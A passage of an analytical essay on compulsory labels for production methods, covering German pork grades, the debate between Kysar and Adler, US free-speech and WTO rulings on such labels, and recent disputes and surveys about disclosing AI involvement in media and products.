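Germany is trying to introduce labels for pork like the EU's labels for eggs. A 2023 law sorts fresh pork into five grades by how the pigs were kept during fattening. The lowest grade, "Stall", means an indoor pen that meets the legal minimum. The higher grades, in ascending order, are an indoor pen with more space, a barn open to fresh air, access to the outdoors, and organic. The labels were due to become compulsory in August 2025, but parliament postponed them to March 2026 and then to January 2027, so there are no results yet.

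Germany's big supermarket chains began grading meat before the law required it. Since 2019 they have printed a "Haltungsform" ("type of husbandry") grade on pork, beef and poultry. They label the lowest grade as well as the best, contrary to the argument for compulsory labels, which assumes that sellers won't voluntarily disclose their worst methods. This was probably easier because a few chains sell most of the country's groceries, so they could agree on one scale and apply it to nearly all chilled meat. Several chains have since promised to phase out the lower grades of fresh meat by 2030. If they do, the voluntary label, too, will have reduced the choice of cheap meat.

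The compulsory version adds official definitions and inspectors, but shoppers will learn less from it than from the egg code in one respect. It binds only producers in Germany and is voluntary for foreign ones. Eggs must carry a code, but a pork chop without a grade may be an import from any kind of farm.

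## Which preferences about production justify a duty to disclose?

Forcing sellers to print a label needs a justification, even if the label is cheap and changes what people buy. Many lawyers and trade officials have doubted that buyers' preferences about production can provide one. They accept compulsory labels about the finished good, such as its fat content, but distrust labels about how it was made unless the method changes the good. Kysar, a law professor, calls this the process/product distinction and rejects it. He first identifies instrumental, expressive and ethical reasons why buyers care about methods.

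### Why buyers care

On the instrumental account, buyers want their purchases to change how firms make things. In northern American cities in the late 1920s and 1930s, protesters told shoppers "Don't Buy Where You Can't Work", hoping to get more jobs for black workers. Such a preference depends on a prediction about what the purchase will achieve, and critics say shoppers often predict badly.

Kysar replies that shoppers may be weighing effects that regulators ignore. The US government divided oversight of GM food among three agencies, none of which had to consider all the effects together. Suppose a crop brings benefits of 10 and does harm of 4 to health, 4 to wildlife and 4 to organic farmers. If each agency compares the benefits only with the harm it oversees, all three approve the crop, although the total harm is 12. Kysar thinks shoppers are, in some sense, the only people in a position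 to judge the whole. But a shopper who is free to consider every effect may still know little about them, and she can't learn the size of any of these harms from the words "genetically modified" on a packet.

The economist Lawrence Summers raised a different worry, that refusing to buy shirts made in sweatshops may leave the workers worse off, since those who took their jobs voluntarily presumably had no better offer. Kysar answers that a shopper can refuse the shirts and also support foreign aid and labour treaties, and that hiding the facts from her narrows her choices too. This makes her position consistent, but it doesn't help workers who lose their jobs when a factory closes.

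One shopper's refusal seldom changes much, so the instrumental account has trouble explaining why people pay extra when they could let others do so. On Kysar's expressive account, they value the chance to state a view, whatever the result. He cites a survey of 6,000 people in Switzerland by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who found that people reported greater well-being in cantons with stronger rights of political participation. Foreign residents, who cannot use those rights, benefited less than citizens, which suggests that people value taking part as well as the resulting policies.

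Researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told focus groups how widely manufacturers used GM ingredients. The participants were typically less worried about their health than outraged that these ingredients had been added without their knowledge. Almost all of them wanted mandatory labels, and they talked about wanting to "send a message" to biotechnology companies.

A purchase sends a vague message, because the company cannot tell whether the shopper is protesting or just likes the taste. Shoppers can also send that message by choosing a product with a voluntary "non-GM" label, if one exists and is true. The expressive account therefore gives a good reason to punish false claims, which is how Kysar mainly uses it. He thinks it also strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure, but that seems true only where no voluntary label is available.

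On the ethical account, a buyer wants to live by her convictions even if nobody notices and nothing changes. Enslaved children have harvested some of the cocoa in American chocolate, and she may refuse to eat it simply to have no part in slavery. People who keep kosher also follow their convictions, without trying to reform farming or make a public point. Kysar also considers vegetarians who object to plants that carry animal genes. Howard Beales, who writes on consumer law, had argued that such a plant is no more animal-like than one grown with manure. Kysar points out that people bred, caged and handled animals to develop the plant, and that Beales was deciding for vegetarians what their principles meant.

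The ethical buyer has the clearest need for information of the three, because she has to know how the seller made the particular item she is buying. But her need does not by itself oblige the seller to disclose it.

### Preferences that depend on the rule

Lawmakers cannot decide which preferences justify a duty to disclose just by finding out what buyers want because, as Kysar argues, what buyers want depends partly on the law itself.

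His best evidence is an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, in which one player chose how to divide money with another. In the first version, players could take $5 each, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player. Almost three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, players saw only their own payoffs. Taking the $6 might leave the other player with $1 or with $5, and they could find out which by pressing a button, at no cost. Nearly half did not press it, and most of those took the $6. Of those who pressed it and found that the $6 would leave the other player with $1, 75 per cent chose the equal split.

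Kysar thinks ordinary shops give buyers the same excuse. Shoppers may half know that a cheap shirt came from a sweatshop, but nothing on the shelf makes them face it. A label would, and some would then behave more generously. He does not claim this would reveal their true preferences. In a follow-up study, 30 per cent of players gave up a dollar to leave the game without the other person ever knowing about it. So some people will pay to avoid a moral choice, and a compulsory label would force that choice on them.

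In the example of the 100 buyers, when 20 care about the method, a compulsory label costing 1 per cheap unit lowers total surplus from 360 to 340. Suppose that after a year of reading the label another 30 buyers come to care. Total surplus is then 400 with the label and 300 without it. A government would therefore reject the label if it surveyed buyers before introducing it, but keep it if it surveyed them a year later.

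Kysar uses this point against people who call a compulsory label a subsidy from buyers who don't care to those who do, since the label may change which buyers care. But the same reasoning would let a government justify almost any label by pointing to concern that the label itself created. It is therefore hard to infer from low demand that people wouldn't want the information, or from high demand after a campaign that they needed it.

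Some preferences are less easily changed. People kept kosher long before food had labels, and opposition to GM food in Vermont was about the same in 2014 as in early 2017, after GM labels had appeared. The problem is probably worst for new production methods that most buyers have never thought about, where lawmakers have the least evidence.

### Adler's chicken breast

The law professor Jonathan Adler put the opposing case in a 2016 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He was writing about free-speech law, but much of his argument also applies to what the law should be. Some shoppers buying a chicken breast, he notes, care whether the bird lived in a cage or received antibiotics, and others care how the workers were treated. They might also ask about water pollution, whether the farm is local, what the company does with its profits, which politicians its executives support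 and where they stand on same-sex marriage. If curiosity were enough to justify a compulsory label, the government could require companies to disclose all of this.

Kysar had already encountered this objection in an American court ruling on milk labels. He answered that states would require only information that enough people wanted for a law to pass. Adler thinks that this sets no limit. Any law that passes shows that somebody wanted the information, so the test would approve every label a legislature adopted. Adler is right that the test gives courts and critics no way to call a label unjustified. Kysar's answer works better as a prediction of what states will require, since few process labels have become compulsory. But those that have may owe more to well-organised supporters than to widespread concern, and Adler warns that companies can use such laws to burden their competitors.

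Technology has weakened one part of the objection. Kysar mentions a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who designed a bar-code scanner linked to a database of companies' labour and environmental records. A database can hold everything on Adler's list, while a packet has room for only a few facts. But somebody still has to find and check each fact, and shoppers have limited attention.

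Adler also argues that a true statement need not be neutral. A law could require organic vegetables to carry the words "Produced with animal feces", which could be accurate but would ruin sales. When the government picks one fact out of hundreds for the label, it makes the seller deliver its message that this fact should matter to shoppers.

So Adler proposes "unwitting harm" as the test for which compulsory labels are acceptable. A diabetic who eats more sugar than she realised may fall ill even if she never learns why, but a vegetarian who unknowingly eats an animal product suffers, in Adler's view, only if somebody tells her. The test therefore allows compulsory labels for sugar, fat and fuel use, but not for ethical or religious concerns.

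The claim about the vegetarian is too broad because it would excuse any deception that the buyer never discovers. Lusk's similar doubt about GM food has the same problem. Adler supports a ban on false claims, so he should accept that the vegetarian has an interest in not eating meat, separate from her interest in not being upset. He could still distinguish lying to her from failing to tell her. His conclusion would then rest on the limited duties of sellers, a better basis than the claim that nobody was harmed.

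### Does autonomy require a label?

Some supporters of labels appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to live by her own values. Alex Leone, in *Labeling GM Foods* (2016), argues that it is paternalistic to keep a plain fact from adults because they might misunderstand it, especially when most of them ask to be told. Leone notes that American law already requires labels that nobody takes for warnings, such as "from concentrate" on orange juice.

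This is a strong reply to people who oppose labels because shoppers would draw the wrong conclusion. It also counts against a government that stops sellers from making true claims. But Leone is too quick to treat not forcing a seller to state a fact as if it were the same as withholding that fact. A government that declines to require a label because of the expense isn't judging anyone's competence.

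Carter and Gruère gave the usual reply, that voluntary "free from" labels already protect autonomy. The philosopher Kirsten Hansen made a similar case in 2004 and argued that people who want the information should pay for it. Streiffer and Rubel (2005) replied that Hansen underestimated what respect for autonomy requires and overestimated the cost of labelling GM food.

Biofortified's *Ethics of labeling* (2010), a blog post about a business ethicist's work on GM food, compares labeling GM food with labeling kosher food. Religious freedom is a fundamental right in the United States and Canada, yet people there expect observant Jews to look for kosher food themselves, and nobody argues that all other food should be labeled non-kosher. *Ethics of labeling* asks why a mere wish to know should create a right to a label if a religious duty does not.

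The comparison works best for people who know what they want. A shopper who keeps kosher knows which foods raise a question and which seals to look for. The people in the FDA's focus groups had not known how much of their food contained GM ingredients, so they could hardly have looked for food without them. A voluntary label can also alert such people, but only if it is common enough for them to see it. Autonomy is therefore a stronger reason to require disclosure when a method is new and little known than when it is well known. Publicity might also inform people as well as a label would.

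How much disclosure autonomy requires also depends on what autonomy means. *Against the Right to Know*, a paper on GM labels, distinguishes neo-liberal, solidarist and perfectionist conceptions of autonomy and sets out when each would support requiring companies to provide information. A ban on fraud can satisfy someone who thinks of autonomy as freedom from interference, but someone who thinks of it as the ability to act on well-founded values will ask for more, possibly including information that shoppers have not requested.

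### A preference that rests on a mistake

Suppose again that either kind of label costs 1 per unit, and that 60 of the 100 buyers object to the cheap method. They value a cheap unit at 4 and a careful one at 10. But 45 of them object only because they wrongly believe the cheap method makes food unsafe. If those 45 knew the facts, they would value either kind of unit at 6, as the 40 buyers who don't care do. The table gives total surplus.

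| | Taking all 60 at their word | Treating 45 as mistaken | After the 45 learn the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 280 | 370 | 370 |
| Voluntary label | 400 | 220 | 400 |
| Compulsory label | 420 | 240 | 330 |

If the government counts everyone's preferences as stated, the compulsory label is best. If it instead counts what the 45 would want knowing the facts, either label does harm while they remain mistaken, because they pay extra for a method that does them no good. The voluntary "free from" label does slightly more harm than the compulsory one, so people who object to pandering to false fears can't simply recommend it. Once the 45 learn the truth, the voluntary label is best.

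Kysar would say that the middle column leaves out what a frightened shopper gains by avoiding the food, since fear is itself unpleasant. He also endorses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that there is value in letting people make choices that others think badly wrong. Both points support letting a frightened shopper buy what she likes, but they are weaker reasons for making everyone else pay for a label that may keep her frightened.

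Leone's remedy is to add a disclaimer. The FDA already asks for one on milk from cows that have not received a synthetic growth hormone, stating that tests have shown no significant difference from other milk. Siipi and Uusitalo (2008), in *Consumer Autonomy and Sufficiency of GMF Labeling*, argue more broadly that a GM label must come with relevant and understandable information if it is to respect autonomy, and that this would also make people less likely to avoid the food out of mere suspicion. Such information would move the market from the middle column of the table towards the last one if people believed it, but the residents of Happyville did not believe what they were told.

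An accuracy test seems compatible with neutrality because it examines buyers' beliefs and not their values, but the two are hard to separate. *Essentialism, Moral Opposition, and the Aversion to Genetically Modified Foods* (Hingston, 2018) reports that many consumers reject GM food on principle despite substantial evidence that it is safe. A government could give people that evidence and count only the objections that remain. But people who think a technology is wrong may also be slow to believe that it is safe, so some of the remaining objections would still rest partly on a mistake.

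An accuracy test would exclude more preferences under Kysar's instrumental account than under the expressive one. An instrumental preference fails the test if the purchase doesn't help anybody. An expressive preference hardly depends on results, so almost nothing could refute it. This makes it easy to defend against charges of ignorance, but also a weak reason to impose costs on other people.

Even a well-founded worry may call for a different label. Leone cites glyphosate, a weedkiller that many GM crops can tolerate, as one reason to label GM food. American use rose from under 25 million pounds in 1992 to more than 250 million in 2013. But farmers also use glyphosate on fields where they grow non-GM crops, and some GM crops weren't modified to tolerate weedkillers. A shopper who wants to avoid glyphosate would learn more from a label about glyphosate than from one about genetic modification.

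### The race or religion of workers

A label stating the race of the people who made a shirt could be accurate and cheap, and in some places most shoppers might once have wanted it. Leone's argument from autonomy and majority support does not obviously exclude such a label, since a racist shopper is also an adult asking for a fact that matters to her.

Kysar acknowledges that preferences about production can be racist. During the civil rights movement, white supremacists boycotted white shopkeepers they considered traitors to their race, and unions have used "union-made" labels to shut out nonwhite workers. He argues that such preferences are objectionable because they concern race, which is no reason to dismiss preferences about processes in general. In his view, the law should protect producers from discrimination based on their status but let buyers respond to social or environmental decisions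 that a manufacturer has made and can reverse.

This test handles the clearest cases, since a factory can stop polluting a river, but a worker cannot stop being black and should not have to change her religion. But an employer can change whom he hires, so the race of his workforce is also, in a sense, a decision he can reverse. A label disclosing the workers' race is wrong because it would give him a reason to dismiss people for their race. The test must therefore include who would be harmed by satisfying the buyer's preference, as well as whether the manufacturer could change the method.

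The test also can't simply exclude every preference about race or religion. In the same years as the "Don't Buy Where You Can't Work" protests, black ministers praised the "Double Duty Dollar", which bought what a shopper needed and also supported businesses that black people owned or that employed them. Kosher rules cover who may handle certain foods as well as how to prepare them. Few people would call these preferences bigoted. Separating them from the white supremacists' boycott requires a moral judgement about what the buyers are trying to do and how it affects other people.

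The judgement is easier if the label is voluntary. The law can let a shop advertise that its owner is black, or let a rabbi certify a winery, without making every other shop and winery state the race or religion of its staff. Voluntary labels help people find each other, but a duty to disclose would expose workers everywhere to hostile customers. Acceptable preferences about workers' identity therefore seem to justify allowing labels but not requiring them.

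Adler's test excludes a compulsory race label without asking whether the buyer is a bigot, because an unlabelled shirt does her no physical or financial harm. That is a real advantage, since officials need not rank people's motives. But the test treats a preference about slavery in exactly the same way. Adler says expressly that if shoppers want to know whether poor children made their clothes, the market should tell them. Somebody who thinks that chocolate made with slave labour is different from chocolate made by Baptists has to bring in a moral judgement that his test was designed to avoid. (A ban may suit slavery better than a label does. The United States already forbids imports made with forced child labour, although campaigners have accused customs officials of failing to enforce the rule against cocoa.)

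### Two buyers in a hundred

Suppose only two of the 100 buyers care about the method. A compulsory label costing 1 per cheap unit then adds 98 to costs, while the two buyers gain 3 each, so total surplus falls from 396 to 304. A voluntary label would raise it to 400. The compulsory label would do better than no label only if it cost less than about 0.06 per cheap unit.

But a voluntary label may never appear. If a certification scheme cost 10 to set up, it would not be worth it to those two buyers, who would gain only 6 between them. An economist might conclude that the scheme isn't worth having, while someone who believes in a right to autonomy might answer that rights do not depend on how many people claim them. By that reasoning, every other group of two would also be owed a label, which brings back Adler's endless list.

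Kosher food shows that a small group can get the information it wants without a law requiring disclosure. Adler points out that many large companies have rabbis certify their products, even though people whose religion requires kosher food are a small part of the market. But observant Jews had rabbinical authorities and agreed rules long before supermarkets existed. A small group with a new or unusual objection may have neither, so telling its members to find their own certifier is not much help.

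A compulsory label can be justified even when few buyers need it. Only one or two Americans in a hundred are allergic to peanuts, yet the law requires packaged food to declare them. Their preference is extremely strong, but strength alone does not explain the rule. Two buyers who would each pay 50 extra for food made by some method could afford a certificate, so they would not need a compulsory label. Compulsion has an advantage with peanuts because someone with an allergy may die after one mistake, sometimes before she knows she has to look for a label. Adler's idea of unwitting harm explains this better than the number of buyers does.

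Kysar's reliance on the legislature works badly for small groups. If public demand decides which labels become compulsory, a majority's mild curiosity will tend to count for more than a minority's deep convictions. The people in his ethical account have the most personal reasons for wanting information, and they include religious believers who went to court over unlabelled GM food. Leone notes that one gene in a fast-growing GM salmon came from the ocean pout, a fish that isn't kosher. It is for observant Jews and their rabbis to decide whether that matters, but the believers who think it does may be too few to persuade a legislature.

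### Choosing without taking sides

Counting the buyers who care favours majorities, and measuring what they would pay favours people with money. Both methods can look neutral because neither requires an opinion about buyers' reasons. A test of physical or financial harm puts health and savings above conscience. Because almost everybody cares about health, officials who apply this test are unlikely to be imposing a minority's values, but a devout vegetarian would not accept that her diet matters less than her fuel bill.

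Kysar accepts that lawmakers must make openly normative judgements about what kind of buying they want to encourage. Adler sees such judgements by government as the reason not to compel disclosure. Both are partly right. As the circularity point implies, a government that does nothing also affects what buyers come to care about, so no rule is neutral in its effects. But a rule that bans false claims and allows true ones applies equally to fair-trade importers, rabbis and companies that advertise using no GM ingredients. To compel one disclosure, the government has to choose that subject over all the others on the list.

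A government can avoid ranking buyers' preferences where a seller's silence would deceive them. It then needs evidence of what buyers assume when there is no production information on a packet or book cover, which is a question of fact. It can also justify a label by the harm a production method does to other people, and treat buyers' preferences as a way to reduce that harm. When Congress required a warning on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals, it did not have to show that shoppers already cared about the ozone layer. The chemicals were exposing everyone to more ultraviolet light, including people who had never heard of them.

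## What have courts and trade tribunals said about compulsory production labels?

A company that objects to a compulsory label can challenge it in court, and a foreign government can challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). American judges ask whether the label violates the company's freedom of speech, while WTO tribunals ask whether it puts imports at an unfair disadvantage. Neither has to decide whether the label's benefits justify its cost.

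### Two tests for compelled commercial speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them. It protects commercial speech, which is roughly what businesses say about the things they sell, less than other speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on an electric utility's advertising, the Supreme Court held that a restriction on truthful commercial speech must serve a substantial interest, directly advance it and go no further than necessary.

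In *Zauderer* (1985) the Court set an easier test for laws that make a business add a fact. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing fact, holding that such a duty need only be reasonably related to preventing deception, as long as the statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later explained in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014) that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to customers, so a business has only a "minimal" interest in leaving a fact out.

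| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial statements about what a business offers | A reasonable link to its aim, and no undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, directly advanced, by means no broader than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |

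Suppose a roaster prints "kind to farmers" on coffee for which it paid growers as little as they would accept. A law that made this roaster add the price it paid would closely resemble Ohio's rule. But a law that made every roaster print the price would also apply to those who had never mentioned farmers, and in their case there would be no misleading claim to correct. Most compulsory production labels are likewise required whether or not the seller has made a misleading claim, and judges have disagreed about whether *Zauderer* covers them.

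### Vermont's blue dot

In November 1993 the FDA approved rBST, a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk, and concluded that the milk was safe. Byrne (2009), in *Cloned Meat, Voluntary Food Labeling, and Organic Oreos*, explains that the FDA requires labels for differences in the food itself, not in how it was made. The agency therefore did not require a label for this milk, but Vermont did in April 1994. Producers had to put a blue dot on products from treated cows, and shops had to display a sign that explained the dot and said the FDA had found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows.

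Dairy companies sued. The trial judge found that most Vermonters did not want to buy milk from treated cows. Some thought the hormone was unnatural or bad for the cows, some worried about their own health, and others feared that a glut of milk would lower prices and ruin small farms.

The Second Circuit, the appeals court for Vermont and New York, nevertheless blocked the law in August 1996 by two votes to one, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Milk hormone labelling law enjoined by appellate court* (1996). The majority in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* applied *Central Hudson* and found no substantial interest. Vermont had relied on strong consumer interest and the public's "right to know", and had not claimed that health or safety prompted the law. The majority held that "consumer curiosity" could not justify compelling even an accurate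 statement. Otherwise, it wrote, there would be "no end to the information that states could require" about production methods. Adler makes the same objection with his list of questions about a chicken breast.

Judge Leval, dissenting in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy*, accused the majority of ignoring the evidence about why Vermonters cared whether their milk came from hormone-treated cows. The hormone's packaging carried warnings about udder infections and reproductive disorders in treated cows. He thought the dairy companies wanted to conceal the hormone's use from people who would act on the information, and that the First Amendment gave them little protection for doing so.

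Leval was right that "curiosity" is a poor word for not wanting to pay for harm to cows. But Vermont's lawyers made the majority's task easier by relying so much on the public's wish to know. They might have done better to say that the state itself wanted to protect cows and small farms.

Later cases support this reading. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a Vermont law that required labels on lamps containing mercury, and it confined *Amestoy* to laws with no purpose beyond satisfying curiosity. Vermont's legislature listed health, environmental and religious reasons for the GM labelling law it passed in 2014. A federal trial judge applied *Zauderer* in 2015 and refused to block the label. Shoppers had much the same reasons for wanting to know about GM food as about rBST, but this time the legislature had adopted those reasons as its own.

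*Amestoy* also did not affect voluntary labels. Tushnet (2010), in *Sixth Circuit invalidates milk labeling rule*, describes an Ohio case as the reverse. Ohio had tried to discourage dairies from advertising that their cows received no hormone, and the Sixth Circuit struck down most of the rule. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, the court held that "rbST free" was not inherently misleading. Ohio could ask for a disclaimer but could not dictate exactly where it went on the carton. By then Walmart and Kroger had already switched their own-brand milk to untreated cows, so shoppers' objections had reached farmers without a blue-dot label.

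### Where the cattle were born

American law used to require origin labels on beef and pork. Under a 2009 rule, meat from an animal born in Canada and raised in the United States could be labelled "Product of the United States and Canada". A 2013 rule required "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States" instead. It also stopped meat packers from processing animals of different origins together and then listing all the countries on every packet. The packers sued, arguing that the label served only "idle curiosity".

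The full D.C. Circuit upheld the label in 2014, holding that *Zauderer* applies to labels that serve purposes other than preventing deception. If the purpose is to inform buyers and is important enough, the government need not prove that the label works, because requiring a fact on the packet is an obvious way to inform them.

The court had more trouble explaining why the purpose was important enough. It relied on a combination of reasons: Congress had required origin labels on various goods since 1890, many people wanted them on food, and they could help shoppers respond to an outbreak of disease in a particular country. In one survey, 71 to 73 per cent of consumers said they would pay for the information. The Department of Agriculture had itself warned that people overstate what they would pay, but the judges thought the surveys reinforced the historical evidence.

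This reliance on history favours labels that resemble old ones. A new production method has no century of labelling behind it.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but wanted a narrower justification. He endorsed *Amestoy* and objected that a general interest in informing consumers would justify any label. He noted that some customers might want to know whether a doctor had ever performed an abortion or which political party a shop's owners belonged to. He upheld the origin label because the government has long supported American farmers and manufacturers against foreign competitors.

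### Tuna and cattle at the WTO

Kavanaugh's justification would have been awkward at the WTO, whose members promise not to use product rules to favour their own producers. Only governments can bring cases there, not private companies. If a government loses and keeps its rule, the WTO can let the winning government raise tariffs on the loser's exports.

Trade tribunals at first took a narrow view of production methods. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty system that preceded the WTO, considered an American ban on Mexican tuna from a fishery that killed many dolphins. The panel held that the United States had to compare Mexican and American tuna as products, and that the fishing method did not change the tuna. This is the process/product distinction that Kysar attacks. But the panel accepted the American "dolphin-safe" label because it left the choice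 to shoppers. (The member governments never adopted the report, so it did not bind anyone.)

Mexico challenged the "dolphin-safe" label again at the WTO in 2008. Companies did not have to use the label, but they had to meet the official conditions if they wanted to make any claim about dolphins. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, therefore treated those conditions as a compulsory regulation.

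In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that informing shoppers and protecting dolphins were legitimate aims for the US "dolphin-safe" label, but found the label's conditions uneven. Mexican boats in the eastern Pacific often catch tuna by encircling the dolphins that swim above them, and the United States denied the label to all tuna caught that way. Boats in other oceans could also kill dolphins, but their tuna qualified with much weaker proof that no dolphins had been killed.

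The United States kept the label but tightened its rules in 2013 and 2016, demanding better proof from the other fleets. In 2017 a WTO arbitrator authorised Mexico to impose trade sanctions worth $163 million a year over the 2013 version, but the Appellate Body approved the 2016 version in December 2018. A government can therefore regulate a label about a production method that leaves no trace in the product, if it treats similar risks alike.

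Canada and Mexico challenged the 2009 US rule requiring origin labels on meat, and in 2012 the WTO Appellate Body found that it discriminated against their cattle. Packers had to track where each animal had lived, and the cheapest way to comply was to buy only American cattle. The tribunal seemed to accept that origin labels can serve a legitimate purpose, but these labels were too imprecise to justify so much record-keeping.

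The United States responded with the more precise rule of 2013, which the D.C. Circuit upheld the following year. The Appellate Body rejected that rule in 2015 because the new labels required even more record-keeping, while much of the beef and pork Americans ate was served in restaurants or sold in processed foods and carried no label. That December an arbitrator authorised Canada and Mexico to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $1 billion of trade a year. Within two weeks Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork, though it kept origin labels for chicken, lamb and some other foods.

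Since January 2026, sellers may print "Product of USA" on meat only if the animal was born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. Beef and pork have thus gone from a compulsory label to a voluntary one with an official definition.

### When a fact is controversial

The D.C. Circuit did not find "Raised in Canada" controversial, but in 2015 a divided panel struck down a label with a moral message. A 2010 law required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The panel rejected that wording partly because it made companies accept moral blame for a war. This is a problem for Kysar's ethical buyer, because the more directly a label addresses her objection, the more likely a judge is to find it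 controversial.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because it concerned abortion, a controversial subject.

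The Court also blocked California's requirement that unlicensed centres say they were unlicensed, even though this was a plain fact about the centres themselves. California had not shown that people were mistaken about the centres' status, and a centre might have had to print 29 words in up to 13 languages on an advertisement that said little else. States must therefore prove that a label addresses a real problem and leaves room for the seller's own message.

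The Court added that it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It did not settle whether *Zauderer* applies beyond preventing deception, or whether a fact becomes controversial when people disagree about its importance. A "from caged hens" label raises the second question because the fact is undisputed but many people disagree about the practice.

### Political videos, training data and prices

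*NIFLA* soon affected a law about AI. In 2024 California restricted deceptive election material that had been digitally created or altered. The law allowed parodies if they carried a label throughout, in text at least as large as any other in the video. Christopher Kohls sued after posting a mock campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of a California law that required a label on Kohls's parody video. The state relied on its interest in fair elections, not on viewers' interest in how Kohls had made the video. Mendez accepted the state's interest as compelling, but he applied strict scrutiny because the parody was not commercial speech. He said the label would also fail the more lenient test for commercial disclosures in *NIFLA*, because it would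 cover almost the whole screen.

The judge at first left in place a rule requiring audio recordings to carry a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes. But he struck down the whole law in his final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke", and that California could have used narrower rules or paid for public education. California lost despite having about as strong an interest as a state can claim, unlike Vermont, which lost because the court thought its interest too weak.

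California did rely on consumers' interest when it defended a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his decision. He thought *Central Hudson* fit better than *Zauderer* because the law was not aimed at misleading advertisements. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model has learned from certain medical data.

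That example is partly about quality, since a model trained on the right data may give better answers. It therefore gives weaker support to a buyer who cares only about process. Bernal also repeated that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough, and said xAI might still win once both sides had produced more evidence. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

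New York's label for personalised prices raises the issue in *Amestoy* again. Shops that use customers' personal data to set prices by algorithm must print "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Judge Jed Rakoff upheld the law in October 2025. *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (Dabo, 2025) reports that he accepted the state's interest in helping consumers understand how sellers set prices. He applied *Zauderer* and reasoned that the statement is necessarily accurate because a shop has to print it only when it is true (passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

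The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, which decided *Amestoy*. In a supporting brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that New York's law rests on "mere consumer curiosity". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replies that the state has a strong interest in telling people when this kind of pricing occurs. The law concerns prices rather than production methods, but the court's ruling could affect production labels too, because an algorithm leaves no more trace in a price than rBST left in the milk.

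None of these three laws required sellers to disclose that a machine had written a novel or composed a song. A court might treat a short statement on a book's cover or a shop's web page as commercial speech because, like the training-data summaries, it would inform a purchase. A notice that interrupted a song would be closer to the label on Kohls's parody and would probably face strict scrutiny.

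### Lawful labels and worthwhile ones

These rulings are weak evidence about whether a label makes economic sense. Vermont's law failed even though the trial judge found that most residents did not want the milk. The blue dot might therefore have passed the cost rule, depending on how much it cost to keep the two kinds of milk apart. The Second Circuit did not need to work this out because it had decided that consumers' interest was not enough to justify the law.

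The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Constitution allowed Congress to require an origin label for meat, but it left Congress to judge whether the label was worth having. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture told Congress that the label's economic benefits were probably too small to cover its costs.

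## Do buyers care whether a work was made by a machine?

The argument for requiring labels on machine-written novels assumes that buyers care enough to change what they buy or what they will pay. If they don't, the requirement could be pointless even if it survived a court challenge. Americans told interviewers they would pay more for fair-trade coffee, but many switched brands when the price rose. What people say about machine-generated content is no more reliable a guide to what they do.

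### What people say

Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, asked 70 people whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, and 51 of them (72.9 per cent) said yes. Nobody had to pay or name an amount, so someone who would add a penny counts the same as someone who would pay double. Most respondents were students, and all were recruited because they look at digital creative work at least weekly. The researchers had also just shown them samples accompanied by signs of effort, in order to prime them.

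A larger and more representative survey produced about half that figure. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 Americans about a short story just after they had read part of it. 36.6 per cent said they would pay more for human writing, 1.5 per cent said they would pay more for AI writing, and the rest said it would make no difference. Among those who preferred human writing, 81.1 per cent said it was more meaningful, 63.9 per cent cared about writers' livelihoods and 32.5 per cent had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Concern for writers' livelihoods resembles the fair-trade shopper's concern for coffee growers. "More meaningful" is harder to classify, because it could describe either the story or how it came to be written.

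### How a label changes ratings

Most researchers have measured ratings, not purchases. They usually give all participants the same text and vary only what they say about its author, so any systematic difference in ratings must come from what participants were told.

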